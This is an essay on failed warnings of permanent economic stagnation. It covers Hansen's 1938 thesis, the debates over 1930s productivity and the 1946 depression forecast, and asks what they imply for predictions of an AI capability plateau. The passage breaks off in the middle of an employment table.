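# Failed warnings of permanent stagnation and what they say about predictions of an AI plateau

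## What a forecast of permanent stagnation claims and how it can be scored

Secular stagnation is a lasting condition in which an economy fails to reach full employment or normal growth without unusual support, such as large government deficits. "Secular" here means long-term. The term goes back to the American economist Alvin Hansen, who warned in a 1938 address that private investment had become too weak to restore full employment. But unemployment was low for three decades after the Second World War. Other economists gave similar warnings after later recessions, and several of those warnings also failed.

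Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) resemble past warnings of permanent stagnation. One kind predicts a capability plateau, a lasting halt or sharp slowing in what the best AI systems can do. Another predicts that AI will add little to output, however capable the systems become. If confident warnings of stagnation have often failed, one might discount confident predictions of an AI plateau too. Doing so treats the old warnings as a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is. Whether the warnings and the AI predictions belong in the same class depends on what each forecaster claimed and on whether anyone could have told afterwards that the claim was wrong.

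### Recession, trend and potential

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, which explains how a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research dates American booms and slumps, defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A recession therefore ends when activity starts to rise, even if it is still below its old peak. The recession that followed the peak of December 2007 ended in June 2009, but payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014. Stagnation warnings tend to come from periods like those five years, when the economy is growing but has fewer jobs than before the recession. Hansen gave his address in such a period, six months after the slump's low point, which NBER puts in June 1938.

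Trend growth is the average rate at which output rises once booms and recessions are smoothed out. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates such averages as compound annual rates. A compound annual rate is the constant yearly rate that would take the first value to the last. The result depends heavily on which year comes first. For example, if output is 100 at one peak, falls to 95 two years later and reaches 110 at the next peak, four years after the low, it grows by 1.6 percent a year from peak to peak but 3.7 percent a year from trough to peak. The higher figure overstates the trend because it includes the rebound from the recession.

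Potential output is what an economy could produce with its workers and equipment normally employed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress, calls it maximum sustainable output. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 percent a year up to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year after that. Actual output can fall below potential in a slump, and the difference between them is the output gap. Potential output is an estimate, and economists revise it.

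### Where growth comes from

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers gain skills or firms give them more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain, and economists often use it as a rough measure of technical progress.

The method behind it comes from a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. As BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology* sets it out, one starts from a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), in which output Q depends on capital K, labour L and a technology term A that multiplies the whole. Taking rates of change gives the growth-accounting identity:

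ΔQ/Q ≈ a × ΔK/K + (1 − a) × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

Output growth equals capital growth times capital's weight, plus labour growth times labour's weight, plus TFP growth. Capital's weight, a, is its share of the value of output, and labour's weight is the remaining share. Using income shares as weights assumes that competitive markets pay each input what its last unit adds to output, and that doubling both inputs doubles output.

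In an example economy, capital earns a third of income. Over one year, capital grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent and output by 2.5 percent. Capital accounts for 1 point of the output growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves roughly 0.8 for TFP. Labour productivity grows by 1.5 percent, which is the growth in output minus the growth in hours. A little over half of that comes from TFP, and the rest comes from each worker having more capital.

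TFP is a residual, so it includes whatever the other terms miss, such as better management, economies of scale, the movement of resources between firms, and measurement errors. A decade of weak TFP growth therefore does not prove that invention slowed. A burst of spending on AI data centres also might not raise TFP, since buildings, equipment and software count as capital.

### Four claims that sound alike

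People who speak of stagnation may mean that demand is too low to support full employment or that potential output will grow slowly. An AI "plateau" may refer to what the systems can do or to what they add to the economy. These are four different claims, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another.

The demand claim is secular stagnation in the strict sense. Its modern form uses the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate at which saving equals investment at full employment. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* gives a working definition, the inflation-adjusted short-term rate expected when the economy is at full strength and inflation is stable.

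Suppose that at full employment people want to save more than firms want to invest. A lower interest rate would normally close the gap, because it makes saving less attractive and borrowing cheaper. But a central bank cannot push its rate far below zero, since savers can hold cash instead. With inflation at 2 percent, a rate of zero is a real rate of minus 2 percent. If the natural rate, meaning the real rate that would close the gap, is minus 3 percent, the real rate is still one point too high. Planned saving still exceeds investment, so goods go unsold, firms cut jobs, and incomes fall until people save less. The economy settles below full employment and stays there for as long as the natural rate remains that low.

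That is roughly the argument that Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived after the financial crisis. Summers (2014), in *U.S. Economic Prospects*, linked the difficulty of combining adequate growth with financial stability to a substantial fall in the natural rate of interest. Hansen had not framed the argument in terms of that rate. According to Backhouse and Boianovsky, two economists who published a history of the idea in 2015, Lawrence Klein first tied secular stagnation to a negative natural rate in 1947. A year later Don Patinkin objected to the whole idea on the basis of the real balance effect. In a slump prices fall, so the money people hold buys more and they eventually spend more. A shortage of demand should therefore cure itself, though this leaves open how long the recovery would take.

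Economists can't observe the natural rate directly, so they infer it from output, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, and their estimates differ. MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic* gives estimates from two closely related New York Fed models. Between 2019 and 2024, one rose by a quarter of a percentage point, to about 0.75 percent, and the other rose by half a point. Estimates made at the time also differ from those made later with fuller data, and the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2025), cautions against comparing the two. Readers can therefore check a forecast that the natural rate will stay below zero only if the forecaster specifies which model to use and when the estimate should be made.

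A forecast that potential output will grow slowly is a claim about supply. Money and Banking's *A Simple Guide to "Secular Stagnation"* contrasts the demand explanation with the economist Robert Gordon's view that the great contributors to American productivity, such as electricity, indoor plumbing and the car, are in the past. On that view, everyone who wants a job may have one while living standards rise only slowly. Extra government spending would not help much, because there would be no idle workers to hire.

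The two are easy to confuse because each can cause the other. Slow trend growth lowers the natural rate, so weak supply can lead to weak demand. Weak demand can also weaken supply through hysteresis, the lasting damage that a recession does to potential output when workers lose skills and firms cancel investment. As Summers put it, "Lack of demand creates its own lack of supply." But the remedies differ, and so does the evidence. A shortage of demand should show up as idle workers and low inflation, while a weak trend should show up as slow growth with full employment.

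A forecast of a capability plateau is a claim about what AI systems can do. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four courses that AI might take, without assigning probabilities to them. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They succeed more than half the time at software tasks that take a human expert four hours, and at web-navigation tasks that take four minutes. Both figures are double the task lengths that systems could manage when the paper was written, with no progress assumed beyond that. By late 2026 leading systems often complete software jobs that would occupy a skilled person for a day or longer, so a forecast of a software plateau at four hours would already be wrong, and anyone predicting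 a plateau now has to name a higher figure.

Hobbs and colleagues compare their stalled scenario to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison is a good one, partly because of a similarity they do not dwell on: air travel kept growing for decades after aircraft stopped getting faster, and businesses in the scenario continue to adopt AI and build applications on it.

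The remaining type is the small-effect forecast, a prediction that AI will add little to output or productivity over a stated period, whatever the systems can do. For example, CBO expects American output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. A plateau could produce a result like that, but so could rapid technical progress that firms adopt slowly, or progress that runs into a bottleneck, a task that stays slow or scarce and limits the gain from speeding up the others. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise treats capability, adoption and the effect on jobs as separate uncertainties.

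CBO's outlook shows that a forecast can make one of these claims without making the others. It projects slower potential growth and a small contribution from AI. But it also projects that unemployment will fall to 4.2 percent by 2032, which is CBO's estimate of the rate with no slump and no boom, so it doesn't forecast a lasting shortage of demand. The outlook is also consistent with AI models either continuing to improve or stopping.

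### A lost level and a lower growth rate

"Permanent" damage can mean that an economy drops to a lower path and then grows at its old rate, or that it avoids the drop but grows more slowly from then on. The two look much the same for a decade and then diverge. The figures below start from 100.

| Years later | 2 percent growth, no loss | 10 percent loss at the start, then 2 percent growth | 1 percent growth, no loss |
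|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 149 | 134 | 122 |
| 30 | 181 | 163 | 135 |

After the one-off loss, output is 10 percent short in the first year and still 10 percent short in the thirtieth. If growth is 1 percent instead of 2, the shortfall is barely visible at first, but it reaches 10 percent in the eleventh year and about 26 percent by the thirtieth, since (1.01/1.02)^30 is 0.744. An observer ten years after a crash therefore cannot tell from the level of output alone which of the two has happened. The growth rate would distinguish them, but only over a period long enough to average out the recovery.

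Lowering estimates of potential output can completely hide a loss of output. In early 2014, Summers said, the American economy stood about 10 percent below what economists in 2007 had expected its potential to be by then. Economists had since written off half of that shortfall by lowering their estimate of potential, so only the other half still counted as an output gap. The economy looked half-recovered against the new estimate, even though it had not caught up at all with the path expected in 2007.

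The same distinction matters for AI, where a single forecast can be reported as two different numbers. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) gives CBO's estimate as 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) of extra output a year. Over ten years that compounds to the 1 percent that Fortune reported. A reader who took the 1 percent for an annual gain would overstate the forecast tenfold.

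### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a stated quantity, a time horizon, the conditions attached to the forecast, and the result that should follow if those conditions changed. Most famous warnings lack at least one of these. CBO's projections come close to having all four. They project that real GDP, which is output adjusted for price changes, will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. For 2026, CBO also gives a two-thirds chance that growth will fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. A range like that should miss about one time in three, so a single hit or miss would be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

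A forecast has to be scored on the quantity it predicts. Low unemployment is evidence against a forecast of deficient demand, but only weak evidence against a forecast of slow productivity growth. Similarly, a high score on a coding test is evidence against a forecast that AI capabilities will plateau, but not against a forecast that AI's effects will be small. When statisticians revise the quantity, as they do with potential output, a fair comparison uses the definition the forecaster had in mind at the time.

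A forecast of permanent stagnation needs a time horizon because, without one, a long boom can refute it but no number of bad years can confirm it. A recovery might always begin the next year. A horizon that is too short is also a poor test, because two strong years after a slump may be only a rebound, and two weak years after a new technology arrives may come before most firms have adopted it.

A forecast may also be conditional, describing what will happen if policy or some other stated factor does not change. CBO (2026) assumes that laws on taxes and spending generally stay as they are, and its economic forecast reflects trade policy as of November 20, 2025. If Congress passes a large tax cut and growth is higher than forecast, the forecast has not meaningfully failed, because its condition no longer held. Backhouse and Boianovsky make a similar point about Hansen's doctrine, which held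 that prosperity might require continuing government deficits. The post-war decades are usually said to have proved the doctrine wrong, but there was room to argue that government spending was keeping demand up.

With this defence, a forecast could never fail if every recovery were attributed to the unusual support that the forecaster had in mind. So the condition has to appear in the original forecast, not in a later explanation, and there should be some independent evidence of what would have happened without that support. If the condition did not hold and no such evidence exists, the forecast should be scored as "unresolved" rather than as a hit or a miss.

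AI forecasts should be scored the same way. Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, data and money. Suppose someone predicts that scaling will stop producing better models, and then developers find a new training method that restores progress. The prediction may have been correct if it covered only bigger models trained in the old way. If the prediction was that AI would stop improving by a given year, it should be scored as a failure, even though the new method caused it to fail.

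## Hansen's 1938 warning and the technical progress it missed

American national income fell from about $80 billion in 1929 to about $40 billion in 1933, partly because prices fell. The recovery was fast, with real output growing by 7.7 percent in 1934, 8.1 percent in 1935 and 14.1 percent in 1936, according to The National Interest's *The New Deal and Recovery*. But the recovery had started from such a low point that unemployment was still high when the economy turned down again in May 1937.

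The relapse lasted until June 1938. According to Federal Reserve History's *Recession of 1937-38*, real GDP fell 10 percent, industrial production fell 32 percent, and unemployment reached 20 percent. Irwin, in *Gold Sterilization and the Recession of 1937-38*, uses a lower measure of unemployment, which rose from 9.2 to 12.5 percent. Much of the difference arises because only the higher measure counts people on government work relief as unemployed.

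Economic historians tend to blame policy for the 1937–38 recession. Federal Reserve History lists tighter budgets and the Federal Reserve and Treasury's contraction of the money supply as possible causes. Irwin stresses the Treasury's decision to stop incoming gold from adding to the money supply, which seems to have pushed share prices down and interest rates up. At the time, though, a deeper cause was easy to suspect because the recovery had failed before the economy got back to full capacity. Some economists thought an ordinary downturn had coincided with the low phase of a fifty-year Kondratiev cycle. Backhouse and Boianovsky recount that Hansen instead suggested the causes might be structural and long-lasting.

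Hansen moved to Harvard in the autumn of 1937, just as output was collapsing. He grew up in a Danish settlement in South Dakota that relocated to be near a new railway when he was about six, and O'Rourke (2016), in *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?*, finds it easy to see why the frontier and the railways became constant themes in his work. Hansen gave his warning in Detroit on December 28, 1938, as president of the American Economic Association, and published it the following March as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939). He described secular stagnation as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and depressions that deepen by themselves and leave a core of unemployment that nothing seemed to shift.

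### Why full employment needed investment

Hansen started from a premise he expected every school of economics to accept, that an economy at full employment earns more than its consumers spend. Unless the government steps in, firms have to buy the rest of the output by investing in new buildings and equipment. Suppose full-employment income is $80 billion a year and consumers would spend $70 billion of it. Firms then have to invest $10 billion. If they want to invest only $5 billion, some output goes unsold and firms lay people off.

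Hansen doubted that cheap credit would persuade firms to invest more. Following the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, he thought that firms invest when they expect new plant to be profitable, and that the interest rate matters less than most economists supposed. He attributed that profitability to economic progress, which he defined as inventions, the opening of new territory and resources, and population growth.

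Hansen borrowed a distinction from the British economist Ralph Hawtrey to work out how much investment each of these had supported. Capital widening is investment that keeps capital growing in step with output, while capital deepening is investment that raises the amount of capital per unit of output. A laundry widens its capital when it opens a second, identical shop in a growing town, and deepens it when it buys more expensive machines to wash the same number of shirts.

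The statistics available to Hansen suggested that nearly all investment in the previous half-century had been widening. In England, capital had grown by about 2 percent a year from 1875 to 1909, probably a little less than output. In the United States, it had grown by about 4 percent a year from 1890 to 1922, a little more than output. Some industries had deepened their capital, but capital-saving inventions elsewhere had offset this. Investment had therefore depended on growth in total output, and anything that slowed that growth would remove part of the reason to invest.

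Population was a large part of it. Before the First World War output had grown by roughly 3 percent a year in western Europe and nearly 4 percent in the United States, while output per head had grown by about 1.5 percent in both. Most of the rest came from having more people. Since capital had kept pace with output, Hansen gave population growth the same share of the credit for investment as for output. This came to about 40 percent of capital formation in western Europe and 60 percent in the United States in the second half of the nineteenth century. (His rounded growth rates would actually put the European share nearer 50 percent.)

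The effect of new territory was harder to isolate, because settlers and capital arrived together. By 1914 England had put about a quarter of its accumulated capital abroad and France about a seventh, but Hansen had no such figure for the American West. He guessed that territory and population together had accounted for "possibly somewhere near one-half" of all new capital in the nineteenth century. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 60 percent figure for American population growth alone, but he presented all of these numbers as rough, and his argument depends only on the share being large.

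Hansen thought population growth and new territory were both closing as outlets for investment. The American population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s and was growing by half as much in the 1930s. The best forecasts put the increase in the 1940s at a third of the 1920s figure, though they turned out to be badly wrong. There were no important areas left to settle, and he expected foreign investment to play a far smaller role over the next fifty years than it had in the nineteenth century.

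### How slower growth cuts investment

The link from growth to investment is simple enough to write down. O'Rourke traces the formula to a lecture that John Maynard Keynes gave in February 1937 and that Hansen read carefully. If capital stays at a fixed multiple of income, then

net investment ÷ income = growth rate × (capital ÷ income)

*Secular stagnation* (Backhouse and Boianovsky, 2016) describes the accelerator, the dependence of net investment on the growth of income, as central to Hansen's argument. If an economy has an income of 100 and capital worth three years' income, or 300, it has to add 4 percent to its capital to grow by 4 percent, which takes 12 of net investment. If growth slows to 2 percent, it needs only 6, so net investment halves even though income is still rising.

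The slowdown becomes a shortage of demand if people keep trying to save as much as before. Suppose they want to save 12 out of a full-employment income of 100, while firms want to invest only 6. If each dollar of lost income reduces saving by 30 cents, income has to fall by 20 before saving drops to 6. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes firms with idle machines keep investing as much as they had planned.

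Keynes used slightly different numbers. He put capital at about four years' income and saving at between 8 and 15 percent of income, so an economy had to grow by 2 to 4 percent a year to use its savings. With a stationary population, all of that growth would have to come from output per head. Hansen also concluded that output per head would have to grow much faster than it ever had to absorb enough investment for full employment, because a stationary population could keep its living standards rising at the old rate with only half the usual investment. In the example above, an economy that saves 12 percent of its income would need output per head to grow by 4 percent a year, compared with the 1.5 percent Hansen found in the historical record.

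The weak point in Hansen's argument is the assumption that capital stays at a fixed multiple of income. If people save 12 percent of income and the economy grows by 2 percent, capital could in principle rise from three years' income towards six, with the extra saving going into deepening, or more capital per unit of output. Frank Knight and Henry Simons, both economists at the University of Chicago, rejected the idea of a capital glut for this kind of reason. Knight denied that returns to capital tend to diminish as it accumulates, and Simons argued that demand for durable assets rises rapidly when interest rates are very low but still positive. Hansen's former student Evsey Domar agreed that the problem exists only if firms can deepen their capital no further. Hansen inferred such a limit from the ratio's stability over fifty years. But growth was rapid in those years and widening could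 absorb most of what people saved, so the stable ratio is weak evidence of how much deepening firms would do if growth slowed.

### What Hansen expected of technology

With population growth and territorial expansion slowing, Hansen saw technology as the one remaining outlet for investment. He wanted more invention, and told his audience that there was no greater error in analysing current economic trends than to treat technical advance as a major cause of unemployment. He also saw no basis for assuming that new industries would stop appearing.

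But he also saw no basis for counting on new industries that would need as much capital as the railway or the car to arrive quickly. Large industries had come in leaps, with gaps between them. Once an industry stopped growing, it could depress investment even while it stayed busy. American companies had laid new railway track at about the same rate through the 1870s, 1880s and 1890s. Hansen thought this was not enough because, under the accelerator, a steel mill needs new capacity only when orders for rails go up. In his view, no industry of comparable size had emerged in the 1930s to take over from the car.

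Hansen also thought that businesses were becoming slower to use existing inventions. Under strong price competition, a firm has to install a better machine even if it hasn't written off the old one, or a rival will undercut it. A monopoly can wait until the savings from the new machine cover the loss on the old one. Firms were also shelving patents, and unions and trade associations were gaining power over prices and costs.

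Hansen's warning was about investment. In his terms, an invention that cut costs or improved a product helped only if firms had to spend large sums on new capital to use it. He never forecast a technical plateau, so his address is not a direct precedent for predictions that AI will reach one.

### Terborgh's objections and Hansen's reply

The best-known empirical attack came from the economist George Terborgh in *The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (1945). A federation of trade associations for makers of industrial equipment published the book, and businessmen welcomed it as the opposite of New Deal economics. According to Backhouse and Boianovsky, one of Terborgh's objections was that population growth had been slowing, and the frontier had closed, by the end of the nineteenth century, so if these things caused stagnation, it should have come about forty years earlier. The superintendent of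 the 1890 census had already reported that there was hardly a frontier line left to draw.

This objection is strong on territory but weaker on population, because the two men measured different things. Terborgh used the percentage rate of growth, while Hansen stressed the number of people added, which in the 1920s was as high as in any decade in American history. The accelerator formula uses percentage growth, so Terborgh had chosen the better measure, and on that measure the trouble should have started earlier. Still, the number of people added then halved within ten years, a sharp break by either measure. A long, gentle decline without a depression does not prove that a sudden drop would be harmless.

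Terborgh also argued that slower population growth would change the mix of ages and so reduce saving, offsetting some of the lost investment. He disputed that inventions increasingly saved capital. His most interesting objection was to Hansen's search for the next railway. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *George Terborgh's The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (2014) reproduces, he found no evidence that one great new industry does more for investment than ten small ones. "The important thing is the total flow of technological development," he wrote. On this view, failing to see a successor to the car tells an economist very little about how much firms will invest.

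Hansen replied in 1946, rejecting Terborgh's evidence. He said the main point of his thesis was that stagnation was avoidable, because the right policy could keep an economy growing at full employment. He was presenting the thesis as a conditional forecast, and O'Rourke similarly calls it at least as much a policy prescription as a prediction.

Hansen had already stated this condition in *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, where he wrote that full employment depends on private investment in the absence of a positive programme to stimulate consumption. He also discussed tax relief and public works. He thought the government should spend heavily to keep national income from falling below about $60 billion or $65 billion, then taper off its spending as income neared $70 billion, because beyond that point shortages and wage demands would turn much of the extra money into higher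 prices. He put full-employment income at about $80 billion, so he was not proposing to keep spending until the economy reached full employment.

The condition protects his forecast about unemployment, and he relied on it again in the 1950s when he credited the post-war boom to government spending. His claims about population and technology did not depend on what the government did about demand, so they can be judged separately. Economic historians have since measured the technical progress of the 1930s in some detail.

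### Measuring technical progress in the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field (2003) proposed in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that the years from 1929 to 1941 were more technically progressive than any comparable period in American history. His main evidence is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP).

Field used figures that John Kendrick had published in 1961. Kendrick had found the decade unremarkable, with TFP growing by 1.6 percent a year from 1929 to 1937 after 2 percent a year in the 1920s. Their results differ because they used different end years. Measured productivity usually rises as an economy recovers, because firms put underused equipment and staff back to work, so a fair comparison runs from one business peak to another. Unemployment was 3.2 percent in 1929 but 14.3 percent in 1937, on the measure that counts relief workers as unemployed.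 Field argued that 1937 was too depressed to serve as a peak, and 1940 was no better, at 14.6 percent. He used 1941, when the rate averaged 9.9 percent.

Kendrick's data show TFP in the private economy outside farming growing 2.31 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.02 percent from 1919 to 1929 and 1.29 percent from 1941 to 1948. At 2.31 percent a year, the same labour and capital produce about 32 percent more after twelve years. That fits a Hoover Institution review of Field's 2011 book, which reports that output was 33 to 40 percent higher in 1941 than in 1929, with roughly the same number of people working and the same amount of capital in use.

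Because TFP is a residual, Field looked for other signs of technical progress. American companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, up from 66 a year from 1919 to 1928. Research employment in manufacturing rose from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940. Lists of important innovations that several scholars had compiled separately also peak in the 1930s.

The gains reached many industries. TFP growth in electric utilities more than doubled, from 2.51 percent a year in the 1920s to 5.55 percent. DuPont developed nylon and Teflon. Railways treated wooden sleepers to last twenty years instead of eight, and new paints cut the drying time for a car from three weeks to a few hours. Governments built roads quickly, and the value of streets and highways rose from 6.5 percent of the value of private fixed capital in 1929 to 10.7 percent in 1941. The new roads helped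 trucking and distribution become more productive. These gains look much more like the total flow of innovation that Terborgh described than like one major new industry comparable to the railways.

Average productivity might also have risen without any new technique, because firms laid off their least skilled workers first or because the least efficient factories closed. Field answers that such effects should have largely reversed by 1941, when firms were hiring again. War production could not have taught firms much by then either, since military spending was about 5 percent of output in 1941, and that year accounted for only 2.5 percent of military spending from 1941 to 1945.

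### Later revisions and the problem of 1941

The most thorough revision lowers Field's figure. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer rebuilt the estimates for 38 sectors and put TFP growth in the private economy, including farming, at 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Kendrick's data give 2.27 percent for the same measure.

Education explains part of the difference. In 1900 only 11 percent of Americans aged 14 to 17 attended high school; by 1938, 68 percent did. Kendrick had allowed for people moving into better-paid occupations, but not for workers within an occupation becoming better educated. Bakker and colleagues corrected for this by counting an hour of work by a better-educated person as more labour, which moves some growth from the residual to the labour term. They also gave more weight to kinds of capital that yield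 more service each year, which shrinks the residual further. Official post-war statistics use similar methods, so these figures can be compared with later decades more fairly than Kendrick's could. In that comparison, the 1930s rank behind 1948 to 1960, at 1.98 percent, and 1960 to 1973, at 2.21 percent.

Field, by contrast, has revised the growth estimate upward. In 2011 he argued that even 1941 was not a true peak, since unemployment was 9.9 percent, still far above the 3.8 percent of 1948. He estimated from past data that each percentage point of unemployment lowered TFP by about 0.92 percent. Closing the 6.1-point gap would therefore have raised TFP in 1941 by about 5.6 percent, adding 0.47 percentage points to the annual growth rate over twelve years.

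Bakker and colleagues reject this adjustment. If relief workers do not count as unemployed, the 1941 rate was 6 percent, and the same calculation adds less than 0.2 points a year. They doubt that even this smaller adjustment is right, because wages and prices suggest the economy had little slack left. In 1941, hourly pay in manufacturing rose by 10.6 percent and consumer prices by 5 percent. A third of the unemployed in the 1940 census had been out of work for a long time, and the long-term unemployed did little to hold wages down.

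The economist Robert Gordon has proposed a correction that would instead lower the revised estimate by 0.18 points. He thinks firms in the Depression kept old buildings and machines in use for longer than statisticians assumed, and so had more capital than the statistics show. However, Bakker and colleagues know of no evidence that firms delayed scrapping their equipment.

| Estimate of TFP growth, 1929 to 1941 | Part of the economy | Percent a year |
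|---|---|---|
| Kendrick's data, ending in 1941 | Private, without farming | 2.31 |
| The same, adjusted for unemployment in 1941 | Private, without farming | 2.78 |
| Revised for education and type of capital | Private, with farming | 1.86 |
| The same, with Gordon's correction for capital | Private, with farming | 1.68 |

Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, puts the rate at almost 3 percent and still calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century. His critics seem to have the stronger method, since they treat the pre-war and post-war years alike, and the pay and price data for 1941 are hard to reconcile with much slack. But they put the 1930s only 0.12 points behind the 1950s, a gap smaller than the effect of several of the disputed choices. The exact ranking is too uncertain to rely on, but it hardly matters for judging Hansen,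 because even the lowest figure in the table rules out a decade of technical standstill.

### How rapid progress and mass unemployment coexisted

Bakker and colleagues conclude that TFP growth of this size makes Hansen's fears "seem misplaced". That goes a little too far, because Hansen feared a lack of investment, which TFP does not measure. The same accounts that show rapid technical progress also show that private capital barely grew between 1929 and 1941. Hansen was therefore right on the narrow point that new techniques were not drawing in large amounts of capital. Alan Sweezy, an economist in his circle, made much the same argument in 1943. He defined stagnation as idle capacity and unemployment caused by excess saving, and said the 1930s had combined it with rapid technical progress.

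Technical progress raises what an economy could produce, but somebody still has to buy the extra output. From 1929 to 1941, output per hour outside farming grew an average of 2.35 percent a year. At that rate, firms in 1937 could have produced everything they made in 1929 with about 17 percent fewer hours of work. An economy that had only returned to its 1929 output would have left many people without jobs, even before counting those who had joined the labour force since then.

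The decade's technical progress created few jobs and needed little capital. Fewer than 28,000 people worked in industrial research in 1940. Railways raised their productivity largely by reorganising, while they were short of money for new equipment and their capital stock was shrinking. Building new industries around the decade's inventions would have required far more people and money, but firms with idle factories had little reason to start.

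Hansen may also have underestimated how far the economy was below its potential. He estimated full-employment income for 1938 at $80 billion by starting from 1929 income and allowing for lower prices and a larger labour force. He mentioned no allowance for higher productivity. At the average rate above, output per hour would have risen about 23 percent in nine years, although a shorter working week would have offset some of this. If full-employment income was well above $80 billion, the government had more room to spend than Hansen believed when he proposed tapering off its spending at an income of $70 billion.

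Hansen's structural explanation holds up less well than his description. O'Rourke tested it by adding population growth to technical progress for successive periods of British and American history and comparing the total with unemployment. If Hansen was right, unemployment should be high when the total is low. In Britain it was, with a correlation of about −0.8. The American figures look almost the same without the Great Depression, but the Depression does not fit. Population growth was low by American standards, but technical progress was fast and unemployment was extremely high. There are only a few periods to compare, so the test is suggestive at best. Still, it favours the view that the American economy had a fault in its monetary and financial system over the view that it had run out of sources of growth. The policy mistakes of 1937 are a good candidate for that fault.

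Many of the investment opportunities Hansen thought were missing already existed in some form. By 1941, Field argues, petrochemicals and commercial aviation were established enough to expand, television was nearly ready for sale, and the roads and building standards for car-based suburbs were largely in place. All of these attracted heavy investment after the war. Hansen had taken the shortage of investment in the 1930s as evidence that there was little worth investing in.

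## The depression forecast for 1946 and the boom that came instead

In the first half of 1945, 12 million Americans were in the armed forces and the government was buying nearly half of the country's output. The war had ended the mass unemployment of the 1930s, and many economists expected peace to bring it back. In *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, Fogel (2005) counts more than 11 million soldiers and some 9 million defence workers who would need new jobs at about the same time, in a labour force of about 60 million.

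The economist Paul Samuelson gave the best-known warning in 1943. He wrote that if the war ended within six months and the government rushed to demobilise, lift price controls and shrink its deficits to 1930s levels, the result would be "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced". Cafe Hayek's *Post-war "austerity"* reproduces the passage. The war went on for much longer than six months, so his condition wasn't met, but he gave a similar warning without the six-month limit later in the war, in The New Republic's *Unemployment Ahead*.

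In that article Samuelson went through the reasons for optimism and found a little truth in each. Hasty demobilisation after the First World War had not led to disaster. Consumers were putting off buying cars and other durable goods, households and firms were piling up savings, and wartime technology might create new industries. One government statistician, he reported with some disbelief, expected the savings alone to bring forty years of prosperity. Samuelson thought these factors mattered more for later years than for the first months of peace, and were small beside $100 billion of government spending, half of it borrowed. He was sure that the car, aircraft, shipbuilding and electronics industries could not keep even a third of their wartime workers. He wanted the government to cut spending gradually, so that in any six months its cuts exceeded the growth of civilian spending by no more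 than $10 billion.

### How Hagen built his projection

Just after Japan's surrender in August 1945, Everett Hagen, an economist at the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, prepared a "more favorable" and a "less favorable" projection up to mid-1947. He thought the more favorable one was more likely. In both, unemployment reached 8.1 million in early 1946. By mid-1947 it fell to 5.6 million in the more favorable projection and rose to 9.3 million in the less favorable one.

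*Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period* (Hagen and Kirkpatrick, 1947) explains the method. Hagen first fixed everything he thought would not depend on output. He assumed that government spending would follow the planned cuts, with no emergency public works. He also fixed business investment, house building, rents and sales of durable goods, because he expected supply shortages to limit them. The model had no equation that made investment rise when sales rose. Only spending on non-durable goods, such as food and clothing, and on services other than rent depended on income.

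For the first half of 1946, Hagen estimated that each extra dollar of output would add about 47 cents to disposable income, the money households have left after tax. Going by pre-war data, they would spend about 63 cents of each dollar of disposable income on non-durables and services. Multiplying the two gives about 29 cents. For the first quarter, in billions of dollars a year, that led to

output = 114.2 + 0.294 × output

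The 114.2 is the sum of 49.0 for government spending, 13.3 for private investment, 16.5 for durable goods and rent, and 35.4 for the part of spending on non-durables and services that did not vary with output. Solving the equation gives 114.2 ÷ 0.706, or 161.8. Because spending feeds back into income, a $1 error in any fixed item changes the answer by about $1.42.

### How an 8 percent error became a threefold one

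In *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*, Sapir (1949) compared the more favourable projection with what happened. Sapir, who had worked on a similar forecast, wrote that in hindsight it seemed "incredible that we could have missed the signs so badly".

| First quarter of 1946, billions of dollars a year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Private investment, including net exports | 13.3 | 23.1 |
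| Consumer spending | 99.5 | 121.0 |
| Total output | 161.8 | 183.7 |

The government cut its spending faster than Hagen had assumed, which should have made the slump worse. But private investment exceeded the forecast by almost the same amount, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. Nearly all of the $22 billion gap was in consumer spending. Part of the gap was inflation, since Hagen had assumed stable prices. In the prices he used, output was about $175 billion, 8 percent above the forecast.

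An 8 percent error in output could lead to a much larger percentage error in unemployment, because Hagen calculated unemployment by subtracting civilian jobs and the armed forces from the labour force.

| First quarter of 1946, millions of people | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force, including the armed forces | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Civilian jobs | 46.5 | 51.3 |
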